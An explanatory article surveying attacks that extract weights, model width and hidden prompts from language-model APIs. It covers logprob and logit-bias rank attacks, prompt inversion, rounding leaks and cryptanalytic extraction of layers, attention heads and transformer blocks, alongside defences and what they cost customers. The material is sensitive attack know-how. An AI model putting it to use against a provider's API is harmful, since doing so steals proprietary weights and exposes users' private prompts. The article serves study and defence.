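A customer who can only send text to a model still learns about its internals if the interface returns probabilities. Each of the model's many logits is a weighted sum of the d numbers in its final hidden state, a constraint known as the softmax bottleneck. With enough lists of logits, an attacker can find d and recover the unembedding matrix W, which holds the weights, up to a change of basis. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that this works on commercial models.

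### Finding the width and the matrix

Suppose first that the interface returns every logit. The attacker sends n prompts and writes the n lists of logits side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Each list is W times a hidden state, so

Q = W H

where the columns of H are the n hidden states. H has only d rows, so Q has at most d independent columns. Once the attacker has d independent lists, every further list is a combination of them.

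Here are three prompts to the toy model with four tokens:

| Prompt | Hidden state (hidden from the attacker) | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, −1) |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (2, 3, 5, −1) |

The third list equals the first plus twice the second, and the hidden states follow the same relation. The attacker can find this relation from the logits alone. The usual tool is the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions and gives each one a size, its singular value. For this Q the singular values are 7.27, 2.02 and 0. Two are nonzero, so the width is 2.

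In a real model, rounding errors keep the leftover singular values slightly above zero, so the attacker looks for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models and found the width to within 1 for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model's final hidden states span only 757 directions at its normal precision.

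The attacker can also recover a version of W from the same lists. Writing the first two lists as columns produces a matrix with rows (2, 0), (1, 1), (3, 1) and (1, −1). This is W multiplied by [[2, 0], [1, 1]], whose columns are the first two hidden states. In the attacker's coordinates, the third hidden state is (1, 2), the first plus twice the second, and multiplying the recovered matrix by (1, 2) correctly gives (2, 3, 5, −1). Because of the symmetries described earlier, the attacker can't tell which basis the developers used.

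Carlini and colleagues estimated W from the singular value decomposition, which uses all the prompts and reduces rounding error. After they aligned this estimate with the true W using the best linear map, the typical error per entry was between 0.00003 and 0.0006 on the open models, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialized matrix.

### Getting full lists from a restricted interface

OpenAI's API returned only the five highest logprobs at each position, but its logit bias setting let customers add a number they chose to the logits of up to 300 tokens before the softmax. Developers use this setting to encourage or forbid particular words, but an attacker can use it to push any token into the top five.

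Suppose the toy model's interface returns the top two logprobs, and the hidden state is (2, 1), so token 3 ranks first. The attacker adds 10 to the logit of token 2, and the interface now returns −0.0005 for token 2 and −8.0005 for token 3. Subtracting one logprob from the other cancels the softmax's normalizing constant, which they share, and gives token 2 a lead of 8. Since the attacker added 10, token 2's original logit is 2 below token 3's.

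An attacker who gets five logprobs per query and uses one as the reference learns four new logits each time. Getting all the logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries. To find just the width d, the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than d tokens.

A more restricted interface makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the interface returns only the top token's logprob and allows only a bias of 0 or −1. Applying −1 to token 1 raises the probability of token 3 from 61.0% to 71.1%. The increase depends on token 1's original probability, so an attacker can solve for that probability and get the correct value, 22.5%.

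If the interface returns no logprobs, the attacker can search for the smallest logit bias that makes a token rank first. This bias equals the gap between the token's logit and the highest logit. Biasing many tokens in each query speeds up the search.

| Interface | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs, any bias | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top logprob, bias of 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
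| No logprobs, any bias (best method) | 3.7 | 18.0 |

### OpenAI's models and the changes that followed

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models that were available in January 2024. They found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and recovered the matrices for about $4 and $12. A newer model, babbage-002, had a width of 1,536. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800, but OpenAI asked them not to publish those widths. They didn't extract the matrices of those two models, but estimated that doing so would have cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed all five widths.

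OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the logprobs it returned, which blocked the cheapest version of the attack. In 2023, it had already stopped customers from requesting logprobs for every token of their own prompt, a feature that would have made the attack even cheaper. An attacker could still search using logit bias alone, at roughly ten times the cost.

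Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of stealing the matrix alone, and no obvious way to continue into the layers below. But the width gives some indication of the model's total size, and the logits reveal other design choices. LayerNorm, for example, subtracts the average of a hidden state's entries from each entry, which removes one dimension from the hidden states. After subtracting the average list of logits, the attacker finds one dimension fewer if the model uses LayerNorm and no change if it uses the root-mean-square norm. This worked on the ada and babbage data. An attacker could also check whether a provider's fine-tuning service changes the last layer by comparing W before and after fine-tuning.

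### The ellipsoid

An attacker can also use the effects of normalization. Normalized vectors all have nearly the same length, so they lie on a sphere. The learned gains and W stretch this sphere into an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse, and all the model's logit vectors lie on its surface.

Suppose the toy model normalizes its hidden states so that a² + b² = 2, and the attacker has recovered them in a distorted basis, as x = a + b and y = b. Then a = x − y, and the points the attacker sees satisfy

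x² − 2xy + 2y² = 2

which is a tilted ellipse. The attacker fits the coefficients to the observed points and looks for a linear map that turns the ellipse back into a circle. Replacing (x, y) with (x − y, y) does this and restores the original states. But a rotated or reflected circle is still a circle, so the attacker can't choose between this map and its rotations and reflections. Fitting the ellipsoid therefore narrows the ambiguity in W from any invertible matrix to a rotation or reflection.

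The fit works on small models. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipsoid of a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64, with only slight errors from the constant ε in the normalization. The attack is prohibitively expensive for large models because its total cost grows as d³ log d, where d is the model's width. An ellipsoid with an unknown centre has d(d + 3)/2 coefficients, and each list of logits gives one equation, so at a width of 4,096 the attacker needs about 8.4 million lists. Each list takes on the order of d queries through an interface that reveals a few logprobs at a time, and the attacker must use longer prompts once the short ones run out.

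| Model | Width | Lists needed | Cost at September 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | at most 4,650 (estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, priced like GPT-4 Turbo | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

Solving the equations is harder still. There are about d² unknowns, and the usual methods take time proportional to the cube of that number, or d⁶, so doubling the width d multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues timed the calculation on 64 processors at widths up to 256. From those timings, they estimated that a 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, though they warn that this is only a rough guide and haven't ruled out a faster method.

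Each model has its own ellipsoid, so a list of logprobs can identify the model that produced it. Finlayson and colleagues tested outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss against each model's ellipsoid. Every output was closest to the ellipsoid of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished Olmo 2 from its previous training checkpoint.

One proposal is for a provider to give its ellipsoid to a trusted third party. If a user complained about a harmful output and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the logprobs against the ellipsoid. However, a dishonest user could splice together genuine lists from different replies, and a provider could erase the signature by slightly altering the model or its outputs. The scheme also requires the provider to return logprobs for enough tokens to locate a point on the ellipsoid.

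### Recovering prompts from logprobs

Logprobs can expose hidden prompts as well as weights. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) presents PILS, a method that first compresses each list of logprobs into a vector about as long as the hidden state.

The compression again relies on subtraction. In the toy model, subtracting token 4's logprob from those of tokens 1 and 2 turns the hidden state (2, 1) into (1, 0). Any hidden state (a, b) becomes (b, 2b − a), which is the same information in a different basis. PILS doesn't have to undo this change of basis, which would require W, because the network that takes these vectors as input can learn to work in any fixed basis.

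PILS repeats this for every token the model generates and passes the sequence of vectors to a second language model, which outputs a guess at the prompt. Nazir and colleagues trained that second model on about 2 million prompts. For each vector, they used d + 100 randomly chosen tokens in practice, because some smaller sets lost information.

The table shows how often three methods recovered the exact prompt from Llama 2 Chat.

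| Prompts | Earlier method using text only | Best earlier method using logprobs | PILS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training prompts | 21% | 23% | 51% |
| Requests for code | 17% | 8% | 60% |
| Conversations about helpfulness and harm | 1% | 7% | 13% |

The improvement comes from using probabilities from more of the reply, because some parts of a prompt affect them only later in the answer. When PILS used only the first generated token, it recovered 3% of the code prompts, about the same as a basic earlier method. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues estimate that compression reduces the logprobs needed per step from 100,277 to about 4,600, so an attacker could observe 21 steps with fewer logprobs than one step needed before. Llama 3 Instruct was harder to attack, with PILS recovering 22% of the code prompts and 5% of the conversations.

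An attacker who sees only the model's outputs can use these logprobs to recover the final hidden state, up to a change of basis, at the positions where the model generates text. The logprobs don't let the attacker read earlier layers or change activations. The recovered vectors could also serve as extra training targets for distilling a copy of the model.

Even short lists of logits can reveal details that the answer leaves out. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models yes-or-no questions about images, such as whether a picture contained a blue sphere. They trained simple classifiers on the logits for the first word of the answer. The top two logits mostly reflected things that affected the answer, such as blur. With more logits, the classifiers could reliably identify the sphere's material and size, and could partly identify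 other objects in the picture. Someone who uploads the picture already knows all this, so the risk lies in inputs that the person reading the logits isn't supposed to see.

### Token rankings

A provider might hide the probabilities and return only the ranking of the tokens. That ranking still depends on W. In the toy model, token 1 always ranks between tokens 3 and 4, so, ignoring ties, only 8 of the 24 rankings can occur.

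In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) recover W approximately from full rankings. They replace each token's logit with its rank, subtract the average rank and apply the singular value decomposition as before. This works because tokens whose logits rise and fall together also tend to move up and down the ranking together. A large drop in the singular values again reveals the width.

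The proof assumes that the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution and that every token's logit varies by the same amount. In Pythia-70M, the second assumption held well for most tokens, but the first held only roughly. The attack still recovered a fair approximation of W from ordinary text. The approximation improved with more rankings, but the error shrank slowly and may never reach zero.

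Rankings also act as a signature that is much harder to forge than the ellipsoid. After a single training step that changed no weight in Pythia-70M by more than about 0.0001, the updated model could not produce any of the full rankings in the test. Finding a matrix that allows a given set of rankings is NP-hard. In a small experiment with a 128 × 64 matrix, attempts to fit more than 50 rankings generally failed. When a fit succeeded, the fitted matrix allowed none of 2,000 other rankings from the original. An attacker can still steal an approximate copy of W, but forging the signature requires getting the matrix almost exactly right.

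Returning only the top k tokens can preserve the signature and protect the matrix. In half of the tests on Pythia-70M, a list of 370 tokens was enough to rule out a sister model trained on slightly different data. The attack needed a k of about 16,000 to produce a matrix closer to the target than that sister model's. Finlayson and colleagues propose setting k equal to the width as a cautious limit, which would reveal the width but not W. A list of 20 tokens, the most that OpenAI's API returns, is well within that limit but probably too short to tell closely related models apart. One ranking from Olmo 3 8B had to include 2,481 tokens to rule out the version of the same model trained to follow instructions.

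### Estimating a model's size from one logprob per token

NightVision, an attack published in 2026, needs only the logprob of each token the model picks and doesn't use logit bias. The attacker sends the same prompt many times at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and collects logprobs for as many different tokens as possible. Short strings of random Unicode characters work well as prompts because the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. After doing this for 20,000 prompts, the attacker arranges the logprobs in a table by prompt and token, and discards the prompts and tokens with the most missing values until the table is complete. The attacker then applies the rank argument to this table.

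The singular values of this table fade gradually instead of dropping sharply at d, so the result is only an estimate. NightVision then measures how long the model takes to start answering long prompts. For a prompt of ℓ tokens and a model with L layers, it assumes

time ≈ β L ℓ² d + α

and estimates α and β from open models of known size. Solving for L gives the depth, and the width and depth together give a guess at the total number of parameters.

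The reported errors depend on which models the average includes. For width, the average error was 23% over all 32 open models tested but about 40% over a group of mostly larger ones. Small models tend to have narrower hidden states, which take fewer samples to measure. For depth and parameter count, the main reported error is up to 53% for models with more than 3 billion parameters, while a more detailed breakdown gives about 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. The two results cover somewhat different groups of models, but that doesn't clearly explain the discrepancy. A cautious estimate is that depth is off by a quarter to a half, and parameter count by half or more.

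The attack is also expensive. Estimating the width to within 30% typically took about 400 billion tokens, 12 to 190 times as many as the logit bias attack would need. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000. All the test models had 30 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers ran them on their own hardware, where timing is far more predictable than on a busy commercial service. An interface that returns no logprobs blocks the width estimate that the other two depend on.

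### Leakage from rounding

Output probabilities reveal the logits only up to an unknown additive constant. Chen and Gong (2026) found in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that rounding can reveal that constant.

Computers store numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so large numbers are more coarsely spaced than small ones. A machine that keeps three decimal digits can store 9.04, but it rounds 10.04 to 10.0. Suppose two tokens have logits of 9.00 and 8.00, and the attacker adds 1.00 to the first and 2.04 to the second. The exact sums are 10.00 and 10.04, but both round to 10.0. If the software breaks ties in favour of the first token, that token wins. If both original logits were 1 lower, the probabilities would be the same, but the sums would be 9.00 and 9.04, and the second token would win. The attacker can therefore learn something about the absolute size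 of the logits by seeing which token wins.

Computers use binary floating point, where the gap between neighboring numbers doubles at each power of two. By choosing biases that push logits across such a boundary, Chen and Gong can recover two exact logits in at most 52 queries, using only the tokens the model picks. One exact logit, combined with the differences between logits, gives all the others. The method worked on all 128 test inputs for a small Qwen model in each of three widely used serving programs, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. It assumes that the model always picks the top token, that its logits are the same every time and that the attacker knows roughly what range they fall in. On a busy commercial server, the logits may vary between runs.

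Relative logits determine only the difference between each row of the output matrix W and the average row. Exact logits also determine the average row, which completes the matrix. Chen and Gong used exact logits to recover the full 512 × 64 output matrix of a small model, up to a change of basis. The average row matters for recovering parameters but not for making a functional copy, because it has no effect on the probabilities.

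### What the defences cost users

The defences differ greatly in how much they take away from ordinary customers.

| Defence | Effect on attacks | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the largest logit before adding biases | Stops the rounding leak but not the recovery of relative logits | Almost nothing |
| Forbid using logit bias and logprobs together | Makes recovery of W about ten times as expensive | Queries that need both |
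| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Hides exact logits but can reveal rankings | The ability to favour tokens or adjust them slightly |
| Remove logit bias | Blocks every version of the 2024 attack | Fine control over the model's choice of words |
| Return only a short list of top logprobs | Protects W if biases can't change the list | Probabilities of less likely tokens |
| Return no logprobs | Blocks PILS and NightVision's width estimate | The model's own measure of confidence |

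The list of banned tokens still lets a customer learn how the model ranks tokens. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the customer can ban the top token, see which one replaces it, ban that one too and continue down the ranking. Capping the list at 300 tokens would let the customer see only the top 301, too few to recover W from the models Finlayson and colleagues tested.

Removing logit bias altogether would prevent legitimate uses. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers use logit bias to keep a model's output within a required format and to imitate the effects of fine-tuning without changing any weights.

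A provider can also add random noise to the logits, but this hides the matrix better than it hides the width. In a toy model of width 64, Khilar found the correct width even when the noise was as large as the logits themselves, while the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise. The noise would also make the probabilities that customers receive less accurate. Storing weights in fewer bits introduces rounding errors, but these did not hide the width of LLaMA 7B, which Carlini and colleagues found just as easily with 4-bit weights as with 16-bit ones.

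Providers can also change the model, for example by adding extra columns to W and feeding them faint random noise, which makes the model look wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024, with little effect on its predictions. A more thorough change would be to put a nonlinear layer wider than the vocabulary just before the output, so that the logits no longer lie in a small subspace. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last matrix alone would need more than 10 billion entries.

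A provider could instead limit how many biased queries a customer makes about each prompt. But an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, so the provider would have to record and compare every customer's prompts, which creates a privacy problem.

Withholding logprobs is simpler, and the APIs for several leading models already do so. But developers then can't use probabilities to decide when to trust an answer, and outsiders can't check an output against a model's signature. Protecting hidden prompts is a stronger reason to accept these losses than protecting W, which has little value to a thief on its own. Withholding logprobs protects prompts only partly, since the earlier method, which used only text, still recovered 17% of the code prompts exactly.

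## Recovering deeper layers from chosen queries

Output probabilities can reveal W, but most of a model's weights lie in the layers before it. An attacker who can choose a network's inputs can sometimes recover those layers too, at least in small networks. Researchers call this cryptanalytic extraction because it resembles finding a cipher's secret key by encrypting chosen messages. A cipher, like a neural network, alternates linear and nonlinear steps.

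### One ReLU neuron

Suppose a network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs

f = 5x₁ + x₂ + 3 max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 4)

The first two terms stand for the rest of the network. The last term is a ReLU neuron with input weights (2, −1), a bias of −4 and an output weight of 3. The neuron is off when 2x₁ − x₂ < 4 and on when 2x₁ − x₂ > 4.

The attacker knows none of these numbers. They hold x₂ at 0 and gradually raise x₁. The output rises by 5 per unit until x₁ reaches 2, and by 11 per unit after that, so a neuron must switch at (2, 0). Measuring the slope along x₁ and x₂ gives (5, 1) just before the switch and (11, −2) just after. The difference, (6, −3), comes from this neuron alone, because nothing else changed at that point.

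The difference equals the neuron's input weights times its output weight. Because of ReLU's scaling symmetry, the attacker can set the output weight to 1 and use (6, −3) as the input weights. The neuron switches at (2, 0), where its total input must be zero, so the bias for these weights is −12.

The slope change doesn't show which side of the switch is active. The reversed neuron, 3 max(0, −2x₁ + x₂ + 4), is active where the original is inactive, but it changes the slope by the same (6, −3). The attacker has to determine the active side separately, in a step called sign recovery. Once they have the whole first layer, they can calculate its outputs for any input and attack the second layer in the same way. Small errors in the early layers carry over to the later ones.

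### From logits to labels

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov introduced this approach in 2020 for ReLU networks that return exact logits. A 2024 version runs in polynomial time, so its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the network. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues then carried out the whole attack on trained networks in *Navigating the Deep* (2026).

Many classifiers return only a label, such as "dog" or "cat". The attacker then can't measure slopes, but can find the decision boundary, where the label changes. Suppose the example network answers "yes" when f is above 10. The boundary is the line 5x₁ + x₂ = 10 while the neuron is off and 11x₁ − 2x₂ = 22 while it is on. These lines meet at (2, 0), where the neuron switches, so the boundary bends there. With two inputs, two bends are enough to draw the line along which the neuron switches.

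Sign recovery was the main obstacle for attacks that see only labels. The first such attack, in 2024, took exponential time to recover the signs. Carlini and colleagues published a polynomial-time method in 2025, but Ito, Miura and Todo questioned whether it was polynomial in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). Canales-Martínez and Santos set a more limited goal and recovered only some of the layers in *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2025).

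The 2025 method starts at a bend in the decision boundary, moves along the boundary in both directions, and measures how far it gets before a later layer changes state. It needs 100 to 1,000 bends per neuron, and its designers had tested it on trained networks only with access to the networks' internals. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) describes a more efficient method that reuses bends the attacker has already collected. A neuron's weights influence the boundary's direction only on the side where the neuron is active, so across many bends the direction on that side tends to line up more closely with the weights, positively or negatively.

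They tested this on a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. Using 50 bends per neuron, the new method got 506 of 510 signs right in layers 2 to 5, compared with 337 for the older one. This test supplied the exact values of the other parameters. The full attacks did not have this help and targeted much smaller networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on images of digits or clothing. The copies gave the same labels as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 inputs, which were random numbers rather than images.

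Language models mostly use smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, which curve gradually where ReLU bends sharply. Both are close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones, so they resemble ReLU except in a narrow region in between. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) extended extraction to these functions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Lei and colleagues, 2026) attacks convolutional networks, which are often used for images, and *Beyond Feedforward Networks* (Wei, Lei and colleagues, 2026) attacks recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time.

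### One attention head

Attention's nonlinear step, the softmax, has no bend to search for, but it is easy to undo when there are only two tokens. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove that an attacker can recover a single attention head exactly.

Their head takes a sequence of vectors and returns one number. It gives each token x a value, x · v, and a score, xᵀA q, where q is the last token and the matrix A combines the query and key weights. The output is the average of the values, weighted by the softmax of the scores.

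A token submitted alone gets all the weight, so submitting each unit vector alone reveals v. Suppose v is (2, 1). The attacker then submits the vector (2, 0) followed by (1, 0), whose values are 4 and 2. If the output is 3.5, the first token has 75% of the weight, three times as much as the second, so their scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. The last token and the difference between the two tokens are both (1, 0), so the difference in scores is the top-left entry of A.

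Each entry of A takes one query, so the whole attack takes d² + d queries, or about 16.8 million at a width of 4,096. Heads usually work in a much smaller space of r dimensions, and a second algorithm uses this to reduce the query count to a multiple of rd. For a 128-dimensional head at that width, rd is 32 times smaller than d².

Rounding or added noise threatens this method, because a small error in an attention weight close to 0 or 1 causes a large error in the score. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore scale their inputs to keep the weights between 38% and 62%. The attack then tolerates small errors in the outputs, though the tolerable error shrinks as the model gets wider. Under stronger assumptions, an attacker can recover A approximately from an interface that reports only whether the output is positive.

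### Separating several heads

A layer with several heads adds their outputs, and the attacker sees only the total, so some details of the individual heads cannot be recovered. For example, two heads with the same A always attend to the same tokens, so only the sum of their value vectors affects the output. Bhattamishra and colleagues could therefore guarantee a unique answer only under extra assumptions, such as heads that occupy perpendicular subspaces.

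Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, drop that assumption. They merge heads that share the same A, discard any whose value vectors cancel, and recover the rest. To tell the remaining heads apart, they submit one token x followed by m copies of another token q. If a head gives x a weight r times that of a single q, x gets r / (m + r) of the head's attention. As the number of copies rises from one to four, that share falls from 50% to 20% in a head with r = 1, but only from 90% to 69% in a head with r = 9.

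The layer's output, minus its output for q alone, is

c₁r₁ / (m + r₁) + c₂r₂ / (m + r₂) + …

with one term per head, where c is the difference between the values that head gives x and q. H heads have 2H unknowns, and the outputs for 2H different values of m determine them. The attacker doesn't know which term belongs to which head, so further queries with sums of the chosen vectors match the heads from one measurement to the next.

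The full procedure takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, about 2.1 billion for 32 heads at a width of 4,096. It is also sensitive to numerical error, because heads with similar values of r are hard to separate, and Kim and Kim show that errors can grow without any general limit. Their implementation calculates with 180 digits. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack that recovered a layer with six heads and a width of 8 to an accuracy of 2⁻⁵¹, about 15 decimal places.

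### A complete transformer block

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, December 2026) extracts a whole block, made up of attention and a feed-forward layer, each with normalization before it and a residual connection around it. The feed-forward layer uses either ReLU with biases or SwiGLU without them. A SwiGLU neuron passes one weighted sum of its inputs through SiLU and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. The attacker knows the architecture and its dimensions, submits sequences of vectors up to a length limit, and sees only the output vector at the last position.

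The attention and feed-forward layers obscure each other because the feed-forward layer's input depends on unknown attention weights, and the attacker sees the attention output only after the feed-forward layer has added to it. The attack deals with this in four stages.

In stage 1, the attacker finds the combined effect of all the heads on a token's value. For a ReLU block, the attacker makes the last token the zero vector, so every attention score is zero and each head spreads its attention evenly. The attacker then fills some of the other positions with copies of a vector p and the rest with zeros. Doubling the number of copies doubles the attention output, but normalization removes most of this change before it reaches the feed-forward layer, so nearly all the growth in the block's output comes from attention. For a SwiGLU block, the attacker takes the difference between the outputs for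 two tiny, opposite vectors, which nearly cancels the feed-forward contribution.

Stage 2 recovers the feed-forward layer. When the input is a single token, that token gets all the attention, so the attacker can use the result of Stage 1 to calculate the layer's exact input, then subtract the known part of the block's output to get the layer's output. The attacker trains a network on these input-output pairs. A network of the correct width often settles on a poor solution, so for ReLU the attacker first trains one twice as wide, merges the neurons that switch on or off in the same place, and keeps the ones that matter most. For SwiGLU, the attacker finds the directions of the target's neurons from the curvature of a wider trained network. Earlier attacks used tiny steps to search for the points where neurons switch, which would fail at low precision because rounding hides small changes.

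In stage 3, the attacker already knows the feed-forward layer and can work backwards from the block's output to the attention output. One output vector may not be enough, so they also submit the same sequence with every sign reversed. This leaves the attention scores unchanged but reverses the attention output, giving two sets of equations for the same unknown vector. The attacker then uses sequences arranged symmetrically around the last token to separate the heads, and two-token queries to find each head's scores and values.

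Stage 4 adjusts all the recovered weights together until the copy's outputs match those of the complete block.

The attack recovers what Zheng and colleagues call effective parameters, because the symmetries in attention prevent it from recovering the query, key and value matrices individually. For each head, the effective parameters are one matrix that determines the attention scores and another that maps a token to its contribution to the output. Both matrices include the normalization gains. Together with the feed-forward weights, they determine the block's output for every input.

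Zheng and colleagues ran the attack 72 times on blocks with random weights, and it succeeded every time. The blocks had between 2,128 and 1,049,088 parameters. The largest had a width of 256, eight heads and 1,024 feed-forward neurons. The table compares the copies' largest relative error on new inputs with the error from rounding a single number in each format.

| Number format | Largest rounding error in one number | Largest error in the copy's output |
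|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| FP32 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| FP16 | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| BF16 | 0.39% | 0.82% |

In the two 16-bit formats, the copy's error is only about twice the rounding error, so little improvement is possible. The copy's weights are less accurate than its outputs. In the largest ReLU block at BF16, the output error was 0.66%, but the worst neuron's weights were off by 3.1%.

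Recovering the smallest ReLU block took 5.8 queries per parameter, but the largest blocks took only 0.47 for ReLU and 0.26 for SwiGLU. An attacker can use fewer queries than there are parameters because each query returns a whole vector. For the largest SwiGLU block, 268,088 queries returned about 69 million numbers, or 65 for each parameter.

The number of queries may not prevent this attack from working on larger blocks. A block in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has a width of 4,096, 32 heads and 11,008 feed-forward neurons, for a total of about 202 million parameters. The same sampling schedule would need roughly 10.8 million queries for a block this size. Nobody has shown that this many queries would be enough, or that the fitting in Stage 2 would still work.

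Zheng and colleagues also describe a concurrent attack, published by Lin and others in November 2026, that extracts several layers. It separates the layers by scaling the inputs and handles rotary positional encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their position. However, the attack uses an interface that returns the final hidden states at every position, and the experiments used small synthetic models and 128-bit arithmetic.

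### Why "black-box" still means access to representations

These attacks are black-box in that the attacker never looks inside the target. But when the target is one block of a language model, its inputs and outputs are hidden states. The attack is then representation-level, because the attacker chooses the activations that enter the block and reads those that leave it. A server that accepts prompt embeddings gives only half of this access, since the customer can submit arbitrary vectors to the first block but sees only what comes out after the last block.

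A customer who sends text can submit only the vectors in the model's embedding table. That might be enough to recover a lone attention head if the attacker knows the embeddings. The two-token calculation works for any pair of vectors, and the embeddings of d + 1 ordinary tokens would usually point in enough different directions to determine A. The other methods depend more on continuous inputs. To find a ReLU switch, the attacker moves an input along a line, but two tokens give only the endpoints. The attack on a complete block uses zero vectors, vectors with reversed signs and vectors of chosen lengths, which an embedding table is unlikely to contain.

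Continuous inputs also let an attacker recover weights that ordinary inputs leave undetermined. In Khilar's toy network, an attacker who could submit any vector directly to the feed-forward layer could vary the dimensions that ordinary inputs never reach, and the undetermined weights would then affect the output. A copy made this way should also respond to steering vectors as the original does.

What an attacker can recover directly depends on where they can submit these vectors. Ito and colleagues could send any real numbers to the first layer of a network, but they still could not recover some weights in deeper layers directly. If a neuron in one layer is always off wherever a neuron in the next layer switches, an attacker cannot learn the weight connecting them from that switch. They had to infer such weights from the behaviour of the layer after those two.

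Normalization restricts the length of the vectors that reach the feed-forward layer, so even an attacker with access at the block's boundary cannot make a neuron switch if it does so only for longer vectors. Zheng and colleagues assume that every neuron in their ReLU blocks switches somewhere within the reachable range.

### From a synthetic block to a deployed model

| | Block extracted by Zheng and colleagues | Language model behind a text API |
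|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Any vectors up to a length limit | Tokens from a fixed vocabulary |
| Outputs | The full output vector at the last position | Text, sometimes with a few logprobs |
| Depth | One block | Often dozens of blocks |
| Word order | No positional encoding | Usually some positional encoding |
| Weights | Random | Trained |
| Architecture | Known to the attacker | Often secret |

Better outputs alone wouldn't close this gap. With enough logprobs, an attacker can get something close to the output vector these attacks need, but that vector is the output of the whole stack of blocks. The attacker still can't choose the input to the last block, because the earlier blocks determine it.

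Positional encoding disrupts the attacks that repeat a token. These attacks depend on identical vectors getting identical attention scores, but a model that encodes position can score each copy differently. Lin and others show that an attacker who knows the encoding can work around this.

Training may also make extraction harder. Ito and colleagues found that, in ReLU networks, the weights of trained neurons can cluster in similar directions, which makes sign recovery less reliable than with random weights. Zheng and colleagues leave trained language models to future work, along with multiple blocks, positional encoding and grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values.

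An attacker who can submit and read hidden states between blocks can target each block separately, which avoids the obstacles posed by tokens, depth and restricted outputs. The attacker would still have to deal with positional encoding and trained weights.

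## Copying a model whose activations are exposed

An attacker who sees only a block's inputs and outputs has to separate the attention layer from the feed-forward layer. Copying the block is much simpler if the attacker can also see the activations inside it. Nearly all of a transformer's weights are in matrix multiplications, and an attacker who knows the input and output vectors of one multiplication can solve for its matrix without considering the rest of the model.

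### Solving for one matrix at a time

Suppose a layer multiplies a row vector with two entries by an unknown matrix W. The attacker sees that (1, 0) gives (2, 1) and that (1, 1) gives (2, 4). Multiplication by a matrix is linear, so the difference between the inputs must give the difference between the outputs. The input (0, 1) therefore gives (2, 4) − (2, 1) = (0, 3). The outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the two rows of the matrix:

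W = [[2, 1], [0, 3]]

The attacker can now calculate the output for any input. For example, the input (3, 2) gives 3 × (2, 1) + 2 × (0, 3) = (6, 9).

The same method works at any width d. The attacker writes d inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the d outputs as the rows of Y. Then Y = XW, so W = X⁻¹Y, provided the inputs are linearly independent. If the layer also adds a bias, the attacker needs one more pair. At a width of 4,096, a single long prompt might supply enough pairs, because every token has its own hidden state. Zheng and colleagues needed far more queries to extract a much narrower block from outside the model.

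Measurement errors matter most when the inputs are similar. An attacker might see only two outputs, (2, 1) for the input (1, 0) and (2, 1.03) for the input (1, 0.01). To find the output for (0, 1), they have to multiply the difference between the outputs by 100, which turns an error of 0.001 in one output into an error of 0.1 in a weight. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned.

If every input is an exact multiple of (1, 0), the second row of W never affects the output, so the attacker can't learn it, as with the undetermined weights in Khilar's toy network.

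Nonlinear functions such as GELU and softmax contain no secret weights, so an attacker who knows the architecture can compute them. They cause difficulty only when they hide the inputs or outputs of a multiplication. If a ReLU outputs zero, for example, the attacker can't tell how negative its input was.

### Secure inference and shuffled activations

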